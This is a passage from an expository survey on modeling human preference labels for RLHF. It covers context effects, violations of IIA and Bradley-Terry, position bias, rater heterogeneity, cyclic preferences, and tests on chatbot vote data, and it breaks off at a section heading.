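Debreu's example illustrates the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) points out that this can reverse which of the original two options is more popular. The effect violates IIA, but a random utility model can reproduce it if the random terms for similar options are correlated, so that a listener in the mood for Beethoven values both recordings highly.

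The attraction effect goes in the opposite direction. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B makes people more likely to choose A. In an example from *Categorize and randomize* (2024), car A has better quality but worse fuel economy than car B, and the decoy is worse than A in both quality and price. In RLHF, raters might see a detailed answer, a short answer, and a decoy that copies the detailed answer but adds an obvious mistake.

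If the decoy raises A's own share, no random utility model can explain the result. In these models, a rater's utility for each option doesn't depend on the menu. A rater who likes A best of three options must still like it best when one of the others is removed, so adding an option can lower A's share but never raise it. This property, called regularity, holds however the random terms are distributed or correlated.

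Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported violations of regularity in consumer choice in 1982. *Tossing Quantum Coins and Dice* (2021) lists cars, microwave ovens, shoes, beer and apartments among the products for which experiments have found a decoy effect. But later experiments have often failed to find the effect when people saw realistic options, such as photographs of the products, instead of a few numbers describing each one. Answers to a prompt are closer to the realistic case, so developers shouldn't assume that raters are susceptible to decoys.

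The compromise effect occurs when a new, extreme option makes an existing one look moderate. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-range one, and the rest split between the other two. The odds of choosing the mid-range camera over the cheap one rose from 1 to about 2, which violates IIA.

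The paper also counts this as a violation of regularity, but the mid-range camera's share didn't rise in these rounded figures. A random utility model could reproduce the figures if half of the people who prefer the cheap camera to the mid-range one like the expensive camera best. Such tastes would be odd, so a compromise effect seems the better explanation.

The table shows how each effect would change an even split between A and B. The compromise figures come from the camera experiment, where A is the mid-range camera. The other figures are illustrative.

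| Pattern | Third option | A | B | Third | What it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context effect | As good as A and B | 33% | 33% | 33% | Nothing |
| Similarity | Near-copy of A | 25% | 50% | 25% | IIA |
| Attraction | Worse version of A | 58% | 40% | 2% | IIA and regularity |
| Compromise | Extreme option that puts A in the middle | 50% | 25% | 25% | IIA |

A model can explain one of these effects without explaining the others. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute. The rule produces the attraction effect, because a decoy raises the target's rank, but it can never make the middle option the most popular.

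*DeepHalo* (2026) represents context effects by letting each option's utility depend on the others in the menu. Let $v_A(C)$ be the change that C's presence makes to the utility of A. If choices follow Luce's formula with these adjusted utilities, and we ignore effects that require two other options at once, adding C changes the log-odds of A over B by

$$v_A(C) - v_B(C).$$

A near-copy of A makes $v_A(C)$ negative, and a decoy makes it positive. An option that changes both utilities equally doesn't change the odds, so raters may have responded to it even when the odds are stable.

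### What pairwise data cannot reveal

Every comparison in a pairwise dataset has two options, so the dataset can't show any of these effects directly or determine how raters would choose among more options. Yellott proves that more than one kind of independent noise gives Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, but only Gumbel noise also satisfies Luce's axiom for triples. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit on pairs is therefore not evidence that raters would obey IIA when shown three responses.

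*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for correlated utilities. In its model, the utilities of $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution with averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the utilities vary together. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ produce the same set of pairwise choice probabilities, so collecting more pairwise votes can't show which combination is correct.

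The case of equal averages shows why. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. A third option changes this. If A and A′ are near-copies whose utilities have correlation $\rho$, and B's utility is independent of both and equally variable, then B's share of the three-option menu is

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

The formula gives B 33% of the choices when $\rho = 0$, as Luce predicts, 38% when $\rho = 0.5$, 45% when $\rho = 0.9$, and 50% when $\rho = 1$, as Debreu predicts. Pairwise choice rates are the same in all four cases.

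Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best of three options do identify $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, up to changes of scale and level that never affect a choice. Part of the reason is that these choices reveal how common each full ranking is. People who prefer B to C either like B best of the three or rank A first, B second and C third. So the share who prefer B to C, minus the share who choose B from all three, is the share with the ranking A, B, C. The same step works for the other five rankings.

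This limitation matters more to a developer who wants to combine pairs with best-of-four choices, or to predict what people would pick from a list, than to one who collects pairs and only wants the usual scores. Xu and colleagues find that ordinary reward learning and direct preference optimization fail in their examples only when a menu has more than two responses.

### Why near-copies are told apart more decisively

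Correlated noise can still leave a trace in pairs when the near-copies differ in score. Give each response a utility $U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $s_i$ is its score and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise terms of A and B have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference in utility is

$$\operatorname{Var}(U_A - U_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

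Whatever the two responses share cancels in the comparison. A rater who dislikes bullet points, for example, marks down two bulleted answers equally, so that dislike doesn't affect the choice between them. A must have the higher utility to win, so

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A higher correlation reduces the denominator, so the same difference in score produces a more lopsided split. Compared with an ordinary pair whose noise has correlation $\rho_0$, the effective gap is larger by a factor of

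$$k = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_0)}}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}.$$

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) derives the decisiveness multiplier, $k$, for versions of the same chatbot. If ordinary pairs are uncorrelated and near-copies have a correlation of 0.75, then $k = 2$, and a gap that would normally give a 60–40 split gives about 69–31. The multiplier is exact for the normal curve and approximate for log-odds.

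The product rule fails when some pairs are more correlated than others. If all pairs have the same correlation, the multiplier $k$ is 1 for every pair and one set of scores still fits. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies with a score gap of $g$, and each has a multiplier of 1 against C. The log-odds of A over A′ are $kg$, but the comparisons with C imply log-odds of $g$, so the cycle sum is $(k-1)g$. With $k = 2$ and $g = 0.4$, the cycle sum is 0.4. If the near-copies have equal scores, it is zero, which is why pairwise comparisons don't reveal the effect in Debreu's example.

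The effect is an old finding in psychology. In Tversky and Russo's experiment, inmates could tell more reliably which of two rectangles was larger when the shapes were similar. Bakshi and colleagues find multipliers above 1 between related chatbots on Chatbot Arena.

Xing's account of limited attention can lead to the opposite prediction. If raters struggle to notice the difference between two similar answers, their votes should be closer to even than the scores imply, so $k$ would be below 1. Which prediction applies probably depends on the kind of difference. A corrected typo is easy to see when the rest of the text matches, but a changed digit in a long calculation is easy to miss.

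As with the attention levels in Xing's model, votes alone can't identify a separate multiplier for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues solve this problem by deciding which pairs count as related before looking at the votes and estimating one multiplier for each kind of relationship. An RLHF developer could similarly estimate one multiplier for pairs sampled from the same language model and another for pairs sampled from two different ones.

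### Presentation order

A response's position can also influence raters when there are only two options. Let $g$ be response A's score minus response B's, and suppose appearing first adds $b$ to a response's log-odds of winning. A then wins with probability $\sigma(g+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(g-b)$ when it comes second. If $b = 1$ and the two responses are equally good, the one that appears first wins 73% of the time.

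Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring either response, but it doesn't remove its effect. The pooled choice probability is

$$\bar p = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(g+b) + \sigma(g-b)\big],$$

which is closer to one half than $\sigma(g)$. With $b = 1$ and $g = 1$, A wins 88% of the time when first and 50% when second, for an average of 69% instead of 73%. The apparent gap is 0.80. With $g = 2$, it is 1.67. Position bias therefore flattens the curve and shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones.

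Strictly speaking, this violates the product rule. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the pooled log-odds of A over C are 1.67, but those of A over B and B over C add up to 1.60. The cycle sum of 0.07 is so small that detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 29,000 votes per pair, so with random ordering, position bias is a poor explanation for a large cycle sum.

A fixed order is more dangerous because it can produce a nonzero cycle sum even when the scores are perfectly consistent. If A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A, each comparison adds $b$ in the same direction around the loop, so the cycle sum is $3b$. A bias of 0.5 would give a cycle sum of 1.5, as large as the violation in the worked example with a 55% split. Showing the responses in alphabetical order would still add $b$ to the cycle sum.

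If the dataset records positions, a developer can easily correct the bias by estimating A's log-odds separately for each order and averaging the two. In the example with $b = 1$ and $g = 1$, the log-odds are 2 and 0. Their average is the correct gap of 1, and half their difference is $b$. Pooling loses this information because it averages the win rates first. The correction assumes that the bias is the same size in both orders. With few votes per pair, the developer can instead add a single position term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it from the whole dataset.

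### A menu experiment

A dataset builder can test IIA directly by showing raters the same two responses in different menus. The experiment needs four responses to each prompt: A, B, a near-copy of A called A′, and an unrelated response U. A′ might make the same points as A in different words, while U takes a different approach from both A and B. The builder then collects favourites from three menus:

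- A and B alone
- A, B and A′
- A, B and U

Different people should judge the three menus for a given prompt, since anyone who has already chosen between A and B may simply repeat that choice. The builder should randomise the positions and record them. For each menu, the quantity of interest is the log-odds of B over A, which IIA requires to be equal in all three. The main comparison is

$$\delta = \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\bigg|_{\{A,B,A'\}} - \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\bigg|_{\{A,B,U\}}.$$

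A positive $\delta$ means that the near-copy takes more choices from A, relative to B, than the unrelated response does. The menu with U is necessary because adding any third response means more reading and perhaps more careless choices, which could change the odds without any similarity effect. Bakshi and colleagues make the same comparison with language models as judges and find a small positive shift when they pool prompts.

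U should also be about as popular as A′, because otherwise random clicks can produce a difference that looks like a small context effect. Suppose raters prefer A to B two to one but click at random 10% of the time. If the third response would attract 10% of the deliberate choices, the log-odds of B over A are about −0.64. If it would attract 60%, they are about −0.58, because random clicks then make up a larger share of the votes for A and B. Randomising positions doesn't prevent this, since random clicks pull every response's share towards a third in any order. The builder can match A′ and U by checking beforehand that they win about equally often against B.

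The required number of votes depends on how strong the similarity effect is. If A, B and U are equally good and A′ splits A's supporters completely, as in Debreu's example, $\delta$ is 0.69, and about 200 votes on each three-response menu would detect it 80% of the time. For a weaker effect, the nested logit gives a rough guide. This model groups similar options and, for pairs within a group, has a constant decisiveness multiplier $k$. With equal scores, it predicts

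$$\delta = \left(1 - \frac1k\right)\log 2.$$

A multiplier of 1.25 gives a $\delta$ of only 0.14, so each three-response menu would require about 4,900 votes. The builder could collect these votes from 50 prompts, with about 100 votes per menu on each prompt.

With many prompts, the builder should calculate $\delta$ within each prompt and then average. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, and A′ is exactly as good as A on both. If raters obey Luce's axiom on each prompt, adding A′ doesn't change the odds between A and B on either. But in the pooled totals, A falls from 50% to 28% and B from 50% to 44%, with the rest going to A′. The log-odds of B over A rise by 0.43 even though there is no context effect. When prompts have too few votes for separate estimates, the builder can instead use a Mantel–Haenszel estimate, which combines the odds from many small groups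 without pooling their totals.

The builder can use the menu with only A and B to test regularity. If A's share is higher when A′ is present than when A and B are alone, by more than sampling error allows, no random utility model can explain the choices. This is most likely when A′ is visibly worse than A and acts as a decoy. A slightly worse copy could produce both attraction, which lowers $\delta$, and similarity, which raises it, leaving $\delta$ near zero. To separate the two effects, the builder could use one copy that is as good as A and another with an obvious flaw, each in its own menu.

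## When pooled raters break a model that each rater obeys

Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters compare responses A, B and C to the same prompt. Every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0. The first group assigns those scores to A, B and C respectively, the second to B, C and A, and the third to C, A and B. A rater picks the higher-scored response 88.1% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and 98.2% of the time when they differ by 4.

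| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (A-B-C) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Group 2 (B-C-A) | 1.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Group 3 (C-A-B) | 88.1% | 1.8% | 88.1% |
| Pool | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 59% of the time. The log-odds for each pair are 0.377, so they sum to 1.13 around the loop, but the Bradley-Terry model requires a sum of zero. No set of scores can therefore reproduce the pooled probabilities, even though each rater's own probabilities fit the model exactly.

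The failure comes from averaging probabilities. Each rater's log-odds sum to zero around the loop, so their averages across raters do too. But pooled labels measure the average choice probability. Because the logistic function is nonlinear, the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds, so they need not sum to zero.

Pooled choices can violate Bradley-Terry even when all raters agree on the ranking. Suppose everyone ranks the responses A, B, C, but half of the raters are careful, with score gaps of 2 between neighbours, and half are careless, with gaps of 0.5. The pool then chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 86% of the time. Given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry requires 90% for the last pair, and the cycle sum is 0.43. The pooled choices still give the correct ranking, but the estimated gaps depend on which pairs the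 developer compares.

### Asking the same rater twice

In the three-group example, two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time, the figure the agreement formula gives for a 59% split. A rater who judges the same pair twice gives the same answer 85% of the time on average (79% when the gap is 2 and 96% when it is 4). Someone who saw only the 52% figure would probably miss this consistency and conclude that the responses were nearly tied.

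Two other pools provide a comparison. In one, all raters share the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C, so every pair is close. In the other, half the raters have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have 0, 2 and 4.

| Pool | Two raters agree | Same rater agrees twice | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores, near-ties | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Two opposite camps | 50% | 85% | 0 |
| Three rotated groups | 52% | 85% | 1.13 |

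Agreement between raters hardly distinguishes the three pools. Repeat judgements distinguish the near-ties from the other two, because they separate noise within a person from differences between people. Let $q$ be one rater's own choice probability for a pair, which varies from rater to rater. The average agreement of raters with themselves is $1 - 2E[q] + 2E[q^2]$, and the agreement of two different raters is $1 - 2E[q] + 2E[q]^2$, so

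$$a_{\text{same}} - a_{\text{different}} = 2\operatorname{Var}(q).$$

If the two rates are equal, all raters have the same choice probability and the disagreement is noise. In the three-group example, the difference is 33 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.41 in $q$.

But a developer can't tell from repeat judgements whether those differences break the Bradley-Terry model. The two opposite camps disagree as strongly as the three groups, yet their pooled choices split 50–50 on every pair, which fits the model exactly with equal scores. The developer therefore needs the cycle sum to find a violation, and repeat judgements to check whether differences between raters could have caused it.

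The formula assumes that a rater's two judgements are independent once $q$ is fixed. A rater who remembers the first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes raters look more different than they are. A long gap between the judgements reduces that problem, but preferences may change in the meantime, which makes raters look more alike than they are.

### How strong a cycle differing tastes can produce

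The limit described earlier for pooled rankings applies to any mixture of people with consistent rankings, even if they only ever judge pairs. Each ranking agrees with one or two of the three statements around the loop, and each choice probability is the share of judgements that come from rankings where the statement holds. The three probabilities therefore add up to between 1 and 2:

$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2.$$

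The same is true for any number of rater types, and whether or not a person's ranking changes between judgements. It is also true for raters who obey Bradley-Terry, because their choices have the same probabilities as if they drew a new ranking for each judgement.

The three groups give a sum of 1.78, well inside the bound. The cyclic triple from earlier, with its 95% majorities, gives 2.85, which no mixture of people with consistent rankings could produce. A developer who found such a triple would have to look for another cause, such as truly cyclic preferences or a fixed presentation order.

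*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the bound with an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the place nearest to her classroom. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. On any given day she ranks the three places by distance, though her choices look irrational when pooled. The three proportions sum to exactly 2, the most that consistent rankings allow.

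Another student's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but he chooses the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the bound of 2. If he had a consistent ranking on each occasion, he would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. He therefore satisfies weak transitivity but violates the bound, unlike the first adviser, who violates only weak transitivity. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) notes that neither condition implies the other.

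The bound can therefore help separate differing tastes from uneven difficulty. In Si's earlier example of one hard comparison, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the sum around the loop is 2.2, so differing tastes alone could not have produced these probabilities.

The snack choices described earlier, which break strong transitivity, have a sum of 1.81. Si shows that four types of people who never waver would reproduce them exactly:

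- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's

In the full snack data and in an experiment on image similarity, Si finds that differing tastes explain the failures of strong transitivity better than uneven difficulty does. Developers should therefore be cautious about blaming hard comparisons for a violation in pooled labels.

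For up to five responses, checking the bound on every triple shows whether some mixture of rankings fits. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that with six or more, a set of probabilities can pass every such check and still fit no mixture.

### Random utility models can cycle

The pool of three groups is itself a random utility model. For a rater drawn at random, each response has an average utility of 2 plus a random part that depends on the rater's group and on momentary noise. The rater picks the response with the higher utility, yet the majorities form a cycle. Assuming only that raters maximise some random utility therefore does not rule out cycles.

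Zeng and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry from a version that also assumes the random terms are independent draws from the same distribution. The terms are not independent in the three-group pool, because a rater whose group scores A at 4 always scores C at 0.

A cycle can occur even when the responses' utilities are independent. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. X pays 15, 15 or 3, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. If the prizes are independent, X beats Y two thirds of the time, Y beats Z two thirds of the time, and Z beats X five ninths of the time. Three responses whose utilities varied like these prizes would produce the same cycle.

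If the random terms are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the difference between any two of them has the same distribution for every pair. The choice probability is then an increasing function of the score gap alone, which guarantees strong transitivity. If the utilities are instead jointly normal, the difference between any two is symmetric around the difference in their averages, so the response with the higher average always wins the majority. Weak transitivity therefore holds, as Regenwetter and colleagues note, but strong transitivity can fail. Majority cycles in a pool can arise only when tastes fit neither description, as they may when raters fall into distinct camps.

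### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether one person's choices can form a true cycle. The argument matters here because a person whose ranking changes from one trial to the next behaves like a pool of raters.

Amos Tversky used five gambles to test whether a person's preferences can form a cycle. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, and neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. He showed each chance as a section of a wheel without numbers. He expected some people to ignore the small difference between neighbours and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when two gambles were further apart. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles.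 Each judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier choices harder to remember. Several had majority preferences that formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that people can be systematically intransitive.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data. Tversky had used the wrong sampling distribution for his test of weak transitivity, and with the right one, only one of his violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues later found that Tversky's paper had been cited over 600 times in the previous twenty years, and the reanalysis fewer than 25 times.

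Regenwetter and colleagues argued that even a significant majority cycle wouldn't show intransitive preferences, because a person could produce one by using a different consistent ranking on each trial. They tested whether each person's choices satisfied the 1-to-2 bound on every triple. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice shares outside the bound, but chance could explain all but one of these violations.

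They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Only one student violated the bound significantly, in two of the three sets. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The test was reasonably powerful. It detected 77% of violations on average in simulations where they drew the true probabilities at random from outside the bound.

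Birnbaum (2011) agreed in a reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak, but objected to the test. Suppose a person judges three pairs in each of 100 rounds and cycles every time, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other. The person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 66% of the time each. These proportions sum to 1.98, which satisfies the bound even though no round contains a consistent ranking. Jim's adviser produces almost the same three percentages without ever cycling. An analyst has to look at which choices occur together in a round to distinguish the two cases.

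Birnbaum also doubted the test's assumption that repeated choices are independent. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. Some may have gradually changed their preferences during the experiment.

His alternative, the true-and-error model, gives each person a fixed set of preferences within a round, which may or may not be cyclic, and a chance $e$ of answering against them on a given pair. A person who judges the pair twice in that round then reverses with probability

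$$2e(1-e).$$

An 18% reversal rate implies an error rate of 10%, and a 32% rate implies 20%. The error rate matches a Bradley-Terry rater's chance of picking the less favoured response, but the error model doesn't require the errors on different pairs to fit a single set of scores. Because the estimate comes from repeated judgements, it doesn't depend on whether the preferences are transitive.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already applied this model to Tversky's gambles. They tested 417 students with the original prizes and 327 with prizes 100 times as large, and every student judged each of the ten pairs twice. On the triple they analysed most closely, only five students in the first group and one in the second repeated the cycle that Tversky's account predicts. Under the model, the estimated share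 of students with truly cyclic preferences, in either direction, was about 5% in the first group and 1% in the second.

The 327 students are also a real example of how a pool can differ from its members. They repeated their own choices 84% of the time, but the published counts imply that two different students would agree only 62% of the time, which is a typical rate for RLHF labels. Most favoured the better chance of winning, and a minority favoured the larger prize.

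The students' pooled choices break the product rule badly. The gambles are labelled A to E, from the largest prize to the best chance of winning. The pool chose C over A 81% of the time and E over C 75% of the time. Given those rates, Bradley-Terry requires it to choose E over A 92% of the time, but it did so only 80% of the time. The cycle sum is about 1.1, nearly the same as in the three-group example. Its standard error is at most about 0.41, even if each student's votes are correlated in the most unfavourable way, so chance is a poor explanation. Almost none of these students seem to have had cyclic preferences, but two judgements per pair are too few to show whether each student obeyed Bradley-Terry.

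Other gambles have produced more cycles. In the experiment that Birnbaum reanalysed in 2020, 100 people judged eleven triples of gambles twice. On one triple, 26 of them gave the same cycle both times. A rater who obeys Bradley-Terry produces a given cycle at most one time in eight, and so produces it twice in a row at most one time in 64. The same limit applies to any mixture of such raters, so at most one or two people in 100 should have repeated the cycle. (The students who repeated the predicted cycle on Tversky's gambles were within this limit.)

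Repeating a cycle is weaker evidence against transitivity than against Bradley-Terry. Someone with a consistent ranking who found one pair impossible to compare, and never erred on the other two, would show the same cycle both times in one case out of four. Birnbaum allowed for such uneven error rates and still estimated that 51% of people truly had the cyclic preference on that triple. Birnbaum's model fitted that triple poorly, so the exact figure is doubtful. The average estimate across all eleven triples was 18%.

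Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many people violated weak transitivity in predictable ways. By Regenwetter and colleagues' argument, these violations don't establish cyclic preferences, but a predictable pattern is harder to explain by chance changes in people's rankings. Some people probably have cyclic preferences for some specially designed options, but such people were probably rare in the experiments that used Tversky's gambles without selecting for them.

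### Repeat judgements in RLHF data

To apply this reasoning to RLHF, a developer needs to know how often raters repeat their own choices. Ghafouri and colleagues studied rater consistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, but both contain ratings from 0 to 100, not comparisons. PRISM's participants rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms's annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

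Some raters gave very different scores to the same or reworded text. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These results don't measure how often raters agree with themselves, because the items in each PluriHarms pair are similar rather than identical, and in some pairs one item is more harmful than the other. On the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. PRISM contains exact repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues classify 44 of them, but they selected those cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so these examples can't show how common inconsistency is.

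Ratings also can't be converted directly into choice probabilities. A person who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day has inconsistent ratings but would still choose the same response from every pair. But two responses rated 70 and 72 might swap places if their ratings changed by far less than 15 points.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, did use choices. Raters made the same choice again 59% to 74% of the time, which is close to typical agreement between different raters. That would suggest that much of the disagreement in preference data is noise within each person. But these rates come from one small sample, and a fair comparison would need the agreement between different raters on the same pairs.

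Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice. Collecting some repeat judgements would be cheap, because with only 200 repeated comparisons, a self-agreement rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, or somewhat more if a few raters supplied most of them. The developer could swap the positions of the two responses and put other tasks between the first and second judgements, so that raters are less likely to copy their earlier answers.

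Removing inconsistent raters is a riskier use of repeats. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this relationship may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter would change whose views the data represent as well as how noisy the data are.

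### A false model or a usable summary

When each rater obeys the Bradley-Terry model but the pool violates it, the model is false as a claim about the pool's choice probabilities. In the three-group example, fitting the model to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives all three responses the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts a 50–50 split where the pool splits 59–41, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

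The fitted scores can still be a reasonable summary of the population. Each response has an average score of 2 across the three groups, so it is fair to score them equally. No other ranking would match every majority preference either, because whichever response is ranked first, raters in the pool prefer another response to it in 59% of choices between the two.

Little of the problem comes from the product rule, as the loss per label shows. Predicting 50–50 on every pair gives a loss of 0.693 nats. A model that reproduced the pooled 59% splits exactly would reduce it only to 0.676, while a model that was also given each rater's group would reduce it to 0.274. A developer who finds this kind of violation would therefore gain very little by replacing Bradley-Terry with a pooled model that permits cycles. Keeping the formula and giving each group its own scores would help far more, if the developer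 can identify the groups.

The pooled ranking depends on each group's share of the labels. If the first group supplies half of the labels and the others a quarter each, the pool chooses A over B 67% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The majority cycle disappears and the fitted model ranks A first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The cycle sum is still about 1.17, so the product rule fails as badly as before.

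Pooled scores also summarise votes, which can differ from average strength of preference. Suppose 75% of raters favour A over B by a gap of 1 and 25% favour B by a gap of 4. A wins 55% of the choices, so its fitted score is 0.21 higher than B's, but the average gap across raters is 0.25 in B's favour. A single pair can't violate Bradley-Terry, so no test of the model would reveal this difference. (The average is meaningful only if a gap of 1 represents the same strength of preference for everyone, and a large gap might just mean that a rater is very consistent.)

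If the cycle sum is small, the pooled model is adequate for predicting how the same pool will vote, however much the raters differ. But a developer who treats the model's score gaps as the strength of a typical person's preference needs evidence that raters resemble one another, and that evidence can't come from labels without repeats or rater identities.

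## What tests on chatbot votes and RLHF labels have found

Researchers have rarely tested the Bradley-Terry model on RLHF labels, mainly because a test needs loops of comparisons and many votes on each pair, and the datasets aren't structured that way. The table compares some public datasets on both requirements, based on the audit in *Whose Gold?* and the data descriptions by Bakshi and colleagues. A developer planning a test would first need to check the entries marked "unconfirmed" against the data files.

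| Dataset | Labels per pair | Responses to one prompt | Rater identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena vote log, 2023–24 | 1 | 2 | Kept |
| MultiPref | 4 (two crowdworkers, two experts) | 2 per comparison | Each rater's label kept |
| PRISM, opening turns | One person rates every response shown | Up to 4 | Kept |
| MT-Bench human votes | Several on some pairs | Up to 6 | Kept |
| HelpSteer2 | None (combined ratings of single responses) | Unconfirmed | Dropped |
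| HelpSteer3-Preference | Several, exact number unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI summarization comparisons | Several on some pairs, usual number unconfirmed | Several summaries of one post | Kept |

MultiPref has four labels per pair, which is more than most preference datasets have but far too few to test a single triple. With four labels per pair, the cycle sum of 1.1 in the earlier 59% example would have a standard error of about 1.8, so sampling noise would hide it almost completely.

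In PRISM, each participant rates up to four responses on a slider. One person's ratings always form a ranking, so they can't contain a cycle. MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, has answers from six chatbots but only 3,355 votes. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would cost money that a developer could spend on new prompts, which probably do more to improve a reward model.

OpenAI's summarization comparisons come closest to what a test needs. After removing unusable records, Bakshi and colleagues had 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts, about eight per post, and the same summary can appear in several comparisons.

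Researchers usually get around the shortage by treating whole chatbots as the items being compared. Each chatbot answers many prompts, so votes accumulate on every pair of chatbots even if nobody judges the same two answers twice. MultiPref's six chatbots form 15 pairs with about 2,000 labels each, which provides ten independent checks, and Chatbot Arena provides many more. But this approach tests whether each chatbot has a single score, whereas a reward model is built on the assumption that each response to a given prompt has one.

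### Cyclic votes on Chatbot Arena

In July 2026, Xing tested a public set of 57,477 Arena battles between 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. That gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 checks.

The cyclic share of the variation in log-odds was 4.2%. In votes simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. The p-value was 0.008, and the deviance test gave a p-value of 0.007. These votes are therefore unlikely to have come from any set of 32 scores.

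The result depends partly on how the analyst treats ties, which made up 31% of the battles. When each tie counted as half a win for both chatbots, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once the data also included thinly compared pairs. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes. That is plausible, but the result is only moderate evidence because it loses significance under a common way of counting ties.

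No single triangle was responsible. The most extreme had a $z$ of about 3.0, which is unremarkable among so many. Several of the triangles with the largest cycle sums contained closely related chatbots, such as two versions of GPT-4, though Xing attached no significance to this.

The violation was also small. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote compared with using each pair's own win rate. For evenly matched chatbots, a loss of that size means the predicted win rate is typically off by about 2 percentage points.

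### Votes between related chatbots

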